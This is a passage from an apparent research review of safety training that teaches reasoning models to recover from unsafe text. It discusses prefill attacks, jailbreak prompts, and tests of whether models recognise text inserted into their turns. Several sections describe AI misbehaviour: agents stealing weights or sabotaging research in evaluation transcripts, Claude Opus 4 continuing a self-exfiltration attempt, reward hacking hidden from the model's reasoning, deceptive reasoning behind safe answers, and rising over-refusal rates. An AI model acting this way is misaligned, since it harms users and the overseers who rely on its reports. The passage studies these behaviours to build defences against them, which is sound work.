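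Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not face this shortage at first because their models were far from safe. Before training, DSQwen-7B gave safe answers to only 23.4% of one set of plain harmful requests. Their results therefore show how training on its own failures can help a weakly trained model, but they are weaker evidence about a model that already refuses reliably.

Finding failures also gets harder as they become rarer. The researchers tested their guard on 2,935 reasoning prefixes, and 94% of those it flagged were unsafe, as judged by GPT-4o. But about 88% of all the prefixes in the test were unsafe. Based on the published error counts, the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe prefixes and wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe ones. If only 1% of prefixes were unsafe and these error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

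The real figure would probably be better, because the test prefixes came from jailbreak prompts and ordinary safe reasoning should be easier to recognise. False alarms also do limited damage, since the algorithm learns nothing from a prefix if the model continues it safely in all 16 attempts. Failures that the guard misses are a more serious problem. They never enter the buffer, so the model gets no practice at recovering from the unsafe reasoning that is hardest to detect.

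Developers can obtain more failures in several ways, but each moves the training states away from the model's natural failures:

| Source of extra failures | Who writes the unsafe text | What no longer matches |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | The current model | The request |
| Earlier checkpoints | An older version of the model | The kinds of mistake, and perhaps the style |
| Reusing a few rare failures | The current model or a recent version | The variety of mistakes |
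| Less safe models | Another model | Possibly the content, style and kinds of mistake |

Jailbreak prompts can get the current model to produce the unsafe text itself, and they suit a developer who expects such attacks anyway. However, the model may learn to recover only when the request itself looks suspicious.

Earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model from before or during training) are easy to obtain and fail often. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues added first attempts from the original model to SCoRe's training, and found substantial benefits when data was limited. This need not conflict with their finding about fixed first attempts, because the old attempts served only as extra starting points, alongside new ones, and the model wrote its own corrections. In mathematics, Setlur and colleagues also use old solutions as starting points without training the model to imitate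 them. Old text seems to do less harm when the model starts from it than when the model learns to copy it.

Training can get more from a rare failure by starting new attempts partway through it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this for reasoning problems that a model almost always solves. It finds one wrong answer to each problem, cuts it off at several lengths, and estimates how often the model succeeds when it continues from each prefix. It then trains the model from the prefix whose success rate is closest to a chosen target. With a target of 50%, nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, even if the model fails only once in a thousand attempts from the beginning.

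The same procedure could work for safety, using rare unsafe answers in place of wrong ones. It would still need at least one failure per request, and if the model fails once in ten thousand attempts, finding one would take about ten thousand attempts. Most requests would never produce a failure, and the few that did would dominate the training.

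## Whether the model knows the unsafe text is not its own, and how to test recovery

When a model produces too little unsafe text of its own to train on, developers use unsafe text from other models. The model may then learn to recover when it sees text that looks like another model's, rather than text that is harmful, which would not help it recover from its own failures.

Three things have to be true for this to happen:

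1. The model can distinguish other text from its own. It needn't be able to report the difference, as long as the difference shows up somewhere in its activations.
2. The difference can influence whether the model turns back.
3. Training rewards a model that relies on the difference.

### Detecting inserted text

Harmful text is a poor test of whether a model can recognize text it didn't write, because a safety-trained model may disown such text whoever wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore used harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, either in a block of reasoning, in the first 25 or so words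 of the answer, or in a complete earlier answer. After the model continued, they asked whether it had written all of the text attributed to it.

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted earlier answers. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. Opus 4.5 had written these insertions itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to argue for. When other models rephrased the insertions, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold. When Opus 4.5 had five of its ordinary answers to imitate while writing the insertions, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and 0% for both openings and earlier answers.

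Detection was much higher when the question let the model reason first or explained how prefilling works, reaching 95% for inserted reasoning. But many of the cues were superficial. Of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, 97% cited an unusual format, mainly a visible tag that it rarely writes when answering casual questions.

The ability also varied a lot between models. Three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever flagged anything. Most published experiments on recovery training used open-weight models, many of them smaller than these. Still, Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of the insertions when the researchers rewrote them in exaggerated internet baby talk (DeepSeek V3 flagged 7.5%), so a low score can mean that the inserted text was too similar to the model's own writing.

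Models almost never bring up tampering on their own. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations, most of which contained a replaced answer, and collected 38,808 continuations. For every model, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering.

### A difference that the model may not report

A model could process foreign text differently without being able to say that it is foreign. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in output entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

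H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the model is certain, and 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens (in units called nats).

Post-trained models had 3–4 times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. To rule out that some models just write more predictable prose, the researchers measured the entropy of five chat models on their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such effect.

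The effect grew with model size, from roughly absent at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. If recovery training can exploit this effect, the risk may be greater for large commercial models than for the small models used in most recovery experiments.

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it has just read. G. and Lindsey found a representation of surprise in the activations of the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Output entropy rose when they shifted the activations towards high surprise and fell when they shifted them towards low surprise.

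The same model could also report some prefilled answers, but through a different mechanism. In one test, the user asked it to think of a food, and the researchers prefilled "Haggis is". When they replaced the model's stored internal values for that request with those for a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting a prefill, apparently because the answer now matched the stored intention. When they transferred only the part of the change in the directions for entropy and surprise, the model still reported the prefill. So a model that fails Wang and colleagues' detection test may still contain a signal that training could use.

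It is less clear that such a signal would separate foreign text from the model's own failures. If a model was about to refuse but samples a harmful opening by chance, that opening also departs from what it was going to write, so it is surprising too. The difference is in the tokens that follow. Suppose again that the model's slip starts with a token of probability 0.001 and continues with tokens of probability 0.5, while every token of a foreign prefix has probability 0.1. Surprise in the slip starts at 6.9 nats and then drops to 0.7 per token, while in the foreign prefix it stays at 2.3. A model that had learned to turn back at surprising text might catch its own slip immediately or not at all. After a successful jailbreak prompt, even the start of a harmful response might not be surprising, because the model was already likely to comply.

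### What makes a model turn back

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether each model resisted, meaning that it moved away from the position in the inserted text. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (0.08). When the researchers prefilled the start of Opus 4.5's answer, the model flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12%.

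Resistance depended mainly on the position in the inserted text. Opus 4.5's odds of resisting were about 32 times higher when that position conflicted with its usual preference than when it matched. Having another model rephrase the text barely affected resistance, although it greatly increased detection.

The gap was even wider on questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting altered text fell from 67% to 53%. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text, and guessing would give 50%. When the model objected, it typically called the question leading or described the inserted text as its own mistake.

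Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found similar evidence in a study of harmful text, *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They gave ten open-weight models 1,085 harmful requests, with and without a prefilled harmful opening, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the resulting answers on average. The difference was largest for Qwen3-14B, which said it had intended 87% of its ordinary answers and 13% of the prefilled ones.

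That looks like recognition of foreign text, but the comparison is mostly between refusals and harmful answers, so it can't separate authorship from harm. Other results suggest that harm matters more, at least for some models:

- With harmless prefilled text, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B claimed prefilled and ordinary answers about equally often. (The two Gemma models in this test did still claim fewer of the prefilled ones.)
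- When Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not somebody had.
- The researchers edited six models' weights to remove a direction in the activations that drives refusal. The difference between prefilled and ordinary answers then almost disappeared. Removing random directions also reduced it in several models, so the refusal direction isn't the whole mechanism.

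Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine models to identify prefilled answers as not their own and ordinary answers as their own. This worked for every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but most of the nine became more likely to continue a harmful prefix. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose by 28.6 percentage points. The training rewarded only the answer to the follow-up question, so a model can improve at identifying harmful text as not its own while becoming less able to stop partway through it.

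A model's behaviour and its judgement of a text can still depend on who it thinks wrote the text. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 at the start that some of its text might be inserted, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 points, depending on where the text was. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Both are effects of telling a model about authorship. Models without recovery training mostly turn back because of the text's content, but recovery training could make them rely more on authorship if doing so helps them in training.

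### When training would reward the shortcut

Suppose that a model is learning when to turn back and can use two cues, whether the text is harmful and whether it is foreign. Four simple rules are possible, and the table shows where each gives the right result:

| Turn back if the text is ... | Foreign and harmful | Own and harmless | Foreign and harmless | Own and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | Right | Right | Right | Right |
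| foreign | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| both harmful and foreign | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| harmful or foreign | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds of text, all four rules score perfectly. Much recovery training is close to this, because its harmful openings come from a different or altered model, while the harmless answers often come from the model itself. Developers can easily add harmless foreign text, which rules out turning back from everything foreign. But the third rule, which fails on all of the model's own failures, can still be excluded only by training on those failures.

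Real networks combine cues, so the weight each one gets matters in practice. Harm has an initial advantage because safety training has already linked it to refusal. But a style unlike the model's own may be easier to detect than harm in the first few words of an answer.

RECAP also allows a version of this shortcut. Its prefixes always argue for the wrong response, so a model could earn the reward by rejecting any reasoning that doesn't look like its own. The best reply to this objection is that RECAP also made models much safer on jailbreak prompts where they wrote all their own reasoning, which wouldn't have happened if they had only learned to reject foreign text. But they may have become safer partly because they started unsafe reasoning less often, so they may still recover less reliably from their own text than from foreign text. Sel and colleagues' backtracking models had this weakness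 when trained only on planted violations.

### Crossing the sources

To measure how much of the skill depends on the source, an experimenter has to vary the source of the unsafe text in training and in testing separately. The smallest useful version has two sources and an untrained model for comparison. These recovery rates are invented:

| Unsafe text in training | Test on another model's text | Test on the model's own failures |
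|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Another model's | 95% | 60% |
| The model's own | 85% | 80% |

The foreign training text probably doesn't account for all of the 35-point drop in the second row, because even the model trained on its own failures does 5 points worse on them than on foreign text. This suggests that the model's own failures are somewhat harder to recover from. In the last column, training on foreign text raised recovery from the model's own failures by 55 points, and training on the model's own text raised it by 75. In this example, training on foreign text therefore gives about 73% of the benefit.

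The two training runs should use the same requests, grader, amount of training and rule for cutting off the prefixes. Otherwise the result could have any of the explanations left open in the comparison of Self-ReSET with RECAP. A fuller version would add prefixes from a close relative of the model, from an unrelated model family and from a source that appears only in the test.

Collecting the model's own failures for the test takes some care:

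- **They must be current.** The original model's failures give every trained model the same test, but they may no longer resemble what those models write. Experimenters also need new failures from each trained model, and can have each model continue from the others' failures as well as its own. If one model recovers more often than another from both sets, it can't simply have had easier starting points.
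- **The ending must not decide which ones count.** If the experimenter collects only answers that ended in harm, the set will contain too many states that are hard to leave. The prefix should stop where the text first becomes unsafe, whatever the model did next.
- **There must be enough of them.** A model that begins a harmful answer once in ten thousand requests needs about a million answers to supply 100 prefixes. With 100 prefixes, one continuation from each and a true recovery rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 points.

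Tests should also vary depth, the length of the unsafe prefix. Experimenters can cut a foreign text at any length, but the model's own text reaches 200 unsafe tokens only if the model has failed to turn back for 200 tokens. Long prefixes of its own therefore come disproportionately from the cases where it is least likely to recover. A fair test compares the two sources at the same depth and reports how many of the model's own failures get that far. Otherwise, a fall in recovery at greater depths could be due to this selection as much as to length.

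An easier check, based on Wang and colleagues' rephrasing experiment, is to rewrite foreign unsafe prefixes in the style of the model under test while keeping their content the same. If recovery falls sharply, the model was relying on style. If it doesn't, style was probably not the main cue, though the prefixes may still contain kinds of mistakes that the model would never make. A safety-trained model may refuse to do the rewriting, in which case another model would have to imitate its style.

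The test software can also reveal the source of the text. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the program that reloaded saved conversations added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The program's viewer hid the tags from people reading the transcripts, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Experimenters should check the exact input that reaches the model, because if only the foreign prefixes contain such marks, the test measures how well the model notices the marks.

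### Why a high recovery rate can mean more harm

Take two models that each answer 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Enters unsafe states often | Enters them rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 100 | 10 |
| Recoveries | 80 | 3 |
| Recovery rate | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 7 |

The model with the much better recovery rate gives almost three times as many harmful answers, because

harmful answers per request = entry rate × (1 − recovery rate).

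For the first model this is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and for the second it is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007.

The second model isn't necessarily worse at recovering, since it may have learned to avoid the states that are easiest to leave. Its 30% figure is also very uncertain, because with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

Recoveries aren't harmless either. If the text before the model recovers does a tenth as much harm as a complete harmful answer, the first model's total rises from 20 to 28, and the second's only from 7 to 7.3. Training that rewards recovery without penalising the initial slip can encourage frequent slips, as it apparently did in one of Sel and colleagues' backtracking models.

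The recovery rate also depends on what counts as unsafe. If a stricter classifier flags another 100 borderline states for the first model, and all of them end safely, the rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the model hasn't changed and still gives 20 harmful answers.

Prefilling reverses the ranking. When an attacker writes the opening, every answer starts in an unsafe state, so a low entry rate no longer helps. If the same recovery rates held for the attacker's text, 1,000 prefilled requests would produce 200 harmful answers from the first model and 700 from the second. A developer should therefore report how often the model enters unsafe states on its own, how often it recovers from them, how often it recovers from unsafe text it didn't write, and how many answers are harmful overall.

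### Starting in the middle of a misaligned run

For agents, the equivalent of a harmful opening is a series of bad actions. Wang and colleagues built a test from 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent steals model weights, sabotages research or accesses data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and another model helped make them more realistic. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before a late misaligned step and presented everything up to that point as the tested model's own work. The model then wrote one more turn, and a grader judged whether it continued the misaligned behaviour and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

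| Model | Did not continue the misaligned behaviour | Admitted the earlier wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on not continuing the wrongdoing, at about 94%, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku scored about 58%. Opus 4.5 admitted it most often, but in only about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. An agent that quietly returns to its assigned task has stopped adding to the damage, but the user still doesn't know that a copy of the weights is on someone else's server. The test also covers only one turn, so an agent that resumes its sabotage two turns later would pass.

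When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 whether it had produced the earlier messages, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Its good behaviour could therefore depend partly on treating the run as someone else's. The researchers could not check how it would answer about a misaligned run of its own, because such runs are hard to obtain from current models. The 88% also doesn't establish that awareness caused the good scores, because on the harmless questions Opus 4.5 had often said text was not its own without resisting it.

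Developers run similar tests before releasing a model. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 partway through an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server. When the model took the attempt to be its own, it generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as too much deference to a user who happened to be an earlier instance of the model.

By April 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its routine audit included two tests of this kind. In one, an investigator model writes complete harmful turns in the tested model's voice and then continues the conversation. A model that recovers from these turns may still fail to recover from a half-finished answer, which Anthropic describes as the more powerful technique. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly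 more susceptible to prefilled text.

The other test starts from real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of Mythos Preview had behaved badly, mostly by taking reckless actions. This avoids artificial transcripts, and some of the text comes from a model closely related to the tested one. Anthropic points out that the test is biased, because a new model that behaved equally badly but in different situations would look safer than it is. The company found that its results did not vary substantially with which of the two models had supplied the sessions. This is encouraging, but it compares only two sources, both of them Claude models. Such a test can include a new model's characteristic failures only after people have used the model enough to encounter them.

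## Side effects on helpfulness, ability and honest reasoning

A model that has learned to abandon harmful text may also abandon text that only looks harmful. It may get worse at maths and programming if it learns from corrections unlike its own writing. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to keep the model's reasoning safe, but rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to leave things out of it.

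### Breaking off harmless answers

The simplest way for a model to get a perfect score on unsafe prefixes is to refuse everything. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests. These help most when they are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, because a model that refuses anything suspicious can still answer obviously harmless questions perfectly. This is why RECAP gives harmless requests bad prefixes too. When Peng and colleagues put prefixes only on harmful requests, the model became less helpful once more than half of those requests had a prefix.

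A model that can stop anywhere also has more opportunities to stop wrongly. If it has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each sentence of a harmless text, it will cut short about 1% of ten-sentence answers and about 26% of 300-sentence reasoning traces.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-1.7B wrongly refused harmless requests, of a kind that models tend to refuse, after different types of safety training. The rate was 0.2% before safety training, 2.6% after fine-tuning on the model's own safe answers, 13.4% after reinforcement learning and 22.8% after fine-tuning on a small curated dataset called STAR-1. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers also gave the least protection against harmful requests, so it may have caused fewer false refusals partly because it changed the model less.

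Recovery training doesn't have to make models refuse more. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained two models with RECAP on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the smaller model's helpfulness score fell from 67.6 to 67.0, and the larger model's rose from 97.8 to 99.6.

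These tests have the model answer from the beginning, so they provide little evidence about false alarms partway through a response. A better test would have the model continue harmless text that looks suspicious, such as a detective novel scene in which a character is mixing poison.

### What a model loses by imitating another

Researchers call the loss of ability from safety training the "safety tax". Training on another model's answers can cause some of this loss, even when the answers have little to do with safety. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers fine-tuned models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at maths problems that need long reasoning.

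The researchers considered four explanations:

- **The teacher was less capable.** This can't be the whole story, because Qwen models also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are.
- **The text was too surprising.** How improbable the student found the text was only weakly related to the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers were more surprising than chat answers but did much less harm.
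- **Training added noise to the weights.** The researchers trained a model to write in its own style under one label and in the teacher's style under another. It lost ability only under the second label, which random damage wouldn't explain.
- **The student adopted a style in which it reasons badly.** A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its ability, although those answers had nothing to do with the maths tests.

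The researchers favour the last explanation, which also fits their finding that models lost little when trained on text they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate. That text was off-policy because the models would not normally write that way, but it presumably still reflected their own reasoning habits.

This suggests that corrections the learner did not write are riskier than prefixes it did not write, because masking keeps the prefixes out of the loss. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on school maths and general knowledge after training with RECAP, which lets the learner write its own corrections. But fine-tuning on other models' text barely lowered those scores, so the tests may not have been sensitive enough to show the difference.

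de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, controlled the content more tightly. They took answers by GPT-4.1 that showed a particular trait, such as concern for animals, and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. The student kept more of its ability on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it had done the rewriting. However, GPT-4.1's versions instilled the trait more strongly. A developer may therefore have to give up some safety to preserve ability, or the reverse.

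The writer's similarity to the student mattered more than its capability. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while those by Qwen3.6-27B did about as little harm to it as the student's own. But training data from a model in the same family can still hurt performance. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that performance fell significantly when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained on each other's data.

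### When to add the model's own text

The LessWrong post suggests mixing the student's own text into the training or adding some at the end. De la Fuente and Conmy tried both with Qwen3-32B, which they trained on Claude's answers to make it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. Mixing in, from the start, Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests recovered most of the lost GPQA score and kept the new behaviour. Adding them only afterwards recovered the score but eroded the behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests didn't restore the score, so the benefit came from the student's own writing and not just from more varied data.

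The opposite order has worked for removing a planted backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. A short final stage of training on the original model's own text restored ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour, while a version of mixing did worse than no remedy. The better order may depend on whether the goal is to remove a behaviour or add one. The final stage contained no triggers, so it did little to reteach the backdoor, but a new safety behaviour has to survive training on ordinary text that doesn't display it. Recovery is also a new behaviour, and the Gemma-2 model lost most of its recovery skill after 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, which is a reason to mix the data from the start.

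### A copy of the model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation trains a model only on text it wrote itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to safety under the name OPSA. The learner writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text with an extra instruction before the request. The instruction is to refuse briefly if the request is harmful, and to help fully and not refuse if it is harmless. Training then moves the learner's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at each position in the answer.

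Let c be the instruction, π₀ the frozen copy and π the learner. For a request x and an answer y that the learner has written, the loss is

Σₜ KL( π₀(next token | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(next token | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

Training averages this divergence over many requests and answers. The main experiments used an equal mixture of it and the divergence in the opposite direction. The learner is not given c, so training has to build the behaviour into its weights. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert is the same model with better instructions.

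The method works only if the instruction actually makes the copy safer. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate:

flip rate = (harmful requests answered unsafely without c but safely with c) / (all harmful requests).

If the copy answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and the instruction makes 50 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 50%. Measuring the flip rate requires no training, so the researchers could compare 30 candidate instructions with little compute. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training.

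Fu and colleagues say that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly, but results in their appendix suggest that it did. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen3-1.7B refused almost none after training with the weakest instruction and an average of 19% after training with the strongest. The refusal rate varied a lot between runs, but the other two models also refused more of these requests after training with the strongest instruction.

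The main experiment compared OPSA with two kinds of fine-tuning on fixed answers. SafeChain's answers came from a larger outside model, while ThinkSafe's came from the learner itself, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. These are averages over five models:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Score on maths, science and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
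| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Models trained with OPSA lost very little ability on average, though the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 3.7 points. On a combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. The margin was only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe already did well. Qwen3-1.7B gave fewer harmful answers with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, but it refused more harmless requests (11.9% compared with 4.6%).

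OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe may come only partly from who wrote the answers, because OPSA also learns from the copy's full set of probabilities at each position, while ThinkSafe learns from one chosen token. More than half of the average gain in ability came from a single programming test.

OPSA made the models better at resisting prefilled openings, another case where training only on a model's own answers helped with text it did not write. With OPSA, prefilling attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against R1-Distill-1.5B, compared with 14.3% with ThinkSafe, and never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attack that keeps rewriting the request in response to the model's answers.

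Other experiments support the idea that a learner can avoid a teacher's faults by writing its own text. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model so aggressively that its score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.436 to 0.364. A student that learned from this damaged teacher while writing its own text scored 0.430. Milder fine-tuning caused essentially no loss, so imitation doesn't always do this damage.

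On-policy self-distillation can also make a model perform worse. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), the student outperformed the original model when it answered directly during training, but did worse than the original when it wrote out its reasoning, even with the same teacher and reference material. The cause is uncertain because the responses with reasoning were also longer, and training covered a smaller part of each one.

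### Training on fewer tokens

Liu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this kind of training. The first is that the teacher, the instructed copy, recovers less often as the unsafe text gets longer, which makes it a worse guide to what the student should do there. They had the teacher take over after various numbers of tokens and measured how often it reached a safe ending, which they call the teacher rescue rate. The rate fell steeply for long prefixes written by the untrained student.

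The second weakness is that much of the training signal is unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and teacher. Within that 8%, seven in ten were punctuation, common words or other tokens that didn't affect whether the model would refuse. Training on these tokens changes the model's style, which may be how it damages reasoning.

EOPSA, Liu and colleagues' method, deals with both. It limits the student's text to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest limit at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of cases. It then trains only on positions where the teacher's preferred token signals a change of course, a check for danger or an explicit refusal. This leaves about seven tokens per example, compared with several hundred for OPSA.

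| Model | Ability before training | After OPSA | After EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 65.7 | 66.7 |

EOPSA also had the better average safety score on all three models. The differences in ability are small, and scores on single tests often varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. But on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the token filter lowered ability by 1.2 points, while removing the length limit lowered it by 0.6. This fits the idea that irrelevant changes of style cause some of the loss in ability.

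Early in training, the length limit stops the model from practising recovery from points far into unsafe text. In the run that Liu and colleagues describe, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 steps, but by then the model was probably writing less unsafe text to practise on.

### Unsafe reasoning behind safe answers

Because RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, a model can plan a harmful answer at length, refuse at the last moment and still get full reward. Zhou and colleagues call a mismatch between the safety of the reasoning and that of the answer "deceptive safety alignment". Their measure checks only whether the two agree, not whether the model intends to deceive. A reasoning trace counts as safe if it is harmless as a whole, or if in at least one sentence the model recognises the harmful purpose and refuses, stops or redirects because of it. So a model counts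 as deceptive if it recovers only in its answer, but not if it recovers partway through its reasoning.

Their remedy, SARA, starts half of the training examples from bad reasoning, as RECAP does, but changes the reward for harmful requests to

½ × (safety of the trace) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (safety of the answer),

where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. Suppose that a 40-sentence trace scores 0.8 for safety and leads to a perfectly safe answer. The reward is 0.86 if recognition comes after 4 sentences, 0.6 if it comes after 30, and 0.5 if it never comes. An answer-only reward would be 1 in all three cases. For harmless requests, SARA rewards only the helpfulness of the answer.

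Zhou and colleagues tested several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, with unsafe reasoning prefilled:

| What training rewards | Traces that recognise the harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| Safe answer (RECAP) | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| Safe trace | 64.2% | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| Early recognition | 71.6% | 93.3% | 18.5% |
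| All three (SARA) | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |

RECAP made nearly all the answers safe but changed the reasoning much less. SARA halved the rate at which the reasoning trace and the answer disagreed, but it also led to slightly more harmful answers. Rewarding only the safety of the trace improved consistency almost as much without increasing harmful answers. Without prefilling, SARA was barely more consistent than RECAP. The trace and the answer disagreed in 3.6% of responses after SARA and 3.7% after RECAP, while safe answers fell from 98.8% to 95.4%.

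The second column may overstate SARA's performance, because the researchers used the same kind of automated judge to reward recognition during training and to measure it afterwards. A model could learn to write sentences that score well with the judge but have little influence on its answer.

### When training discourages honest reasoning

Google has reported a case in which pressure on a model's written reasoning made that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small training run, which was not part of any production model, features of the solutions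 associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

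SARA's results and Google's are compatible because the incentives differ. In Google's run, a hack could raise the score but mentioning it lowered the score, so the best strategy was to hack without mentioning it. SARA scores the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model gains nothing by writing safe reasoning and then an obviously harmful answer. But if the answer grader misses some kinds of harm, the model faces the same incentive as in Google's run. SARA's safety therefore depends on a reliable grader, and developers most need honest reasoning to check when the grader is unreliable.

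Training on the reasoning trace is easier to justify if users can see it. If only the developer sees it, the trace may be more useful as evidence of what the model is doing. The choice is harder for agents, which may act on their reasoning before they write a final answer.

Self-ReSET is a partial compromise, because it uses the reasoning only to choose where new attempts start and doesn't directly punish the model for writing the unsafe prefix. That should put less pressure on the model to hide unsafe thoughts, though Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this.

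Experiments could test whether SARA improves the model's reasoning or only makes it look better. Researchers could delete the sentences in the reasoning that recognise the harm and see whether the answers become less safe. They could also give the model tasks with a known flaw in the grading and count, before and after training, how often the model exploits the flaw without mentioning it.
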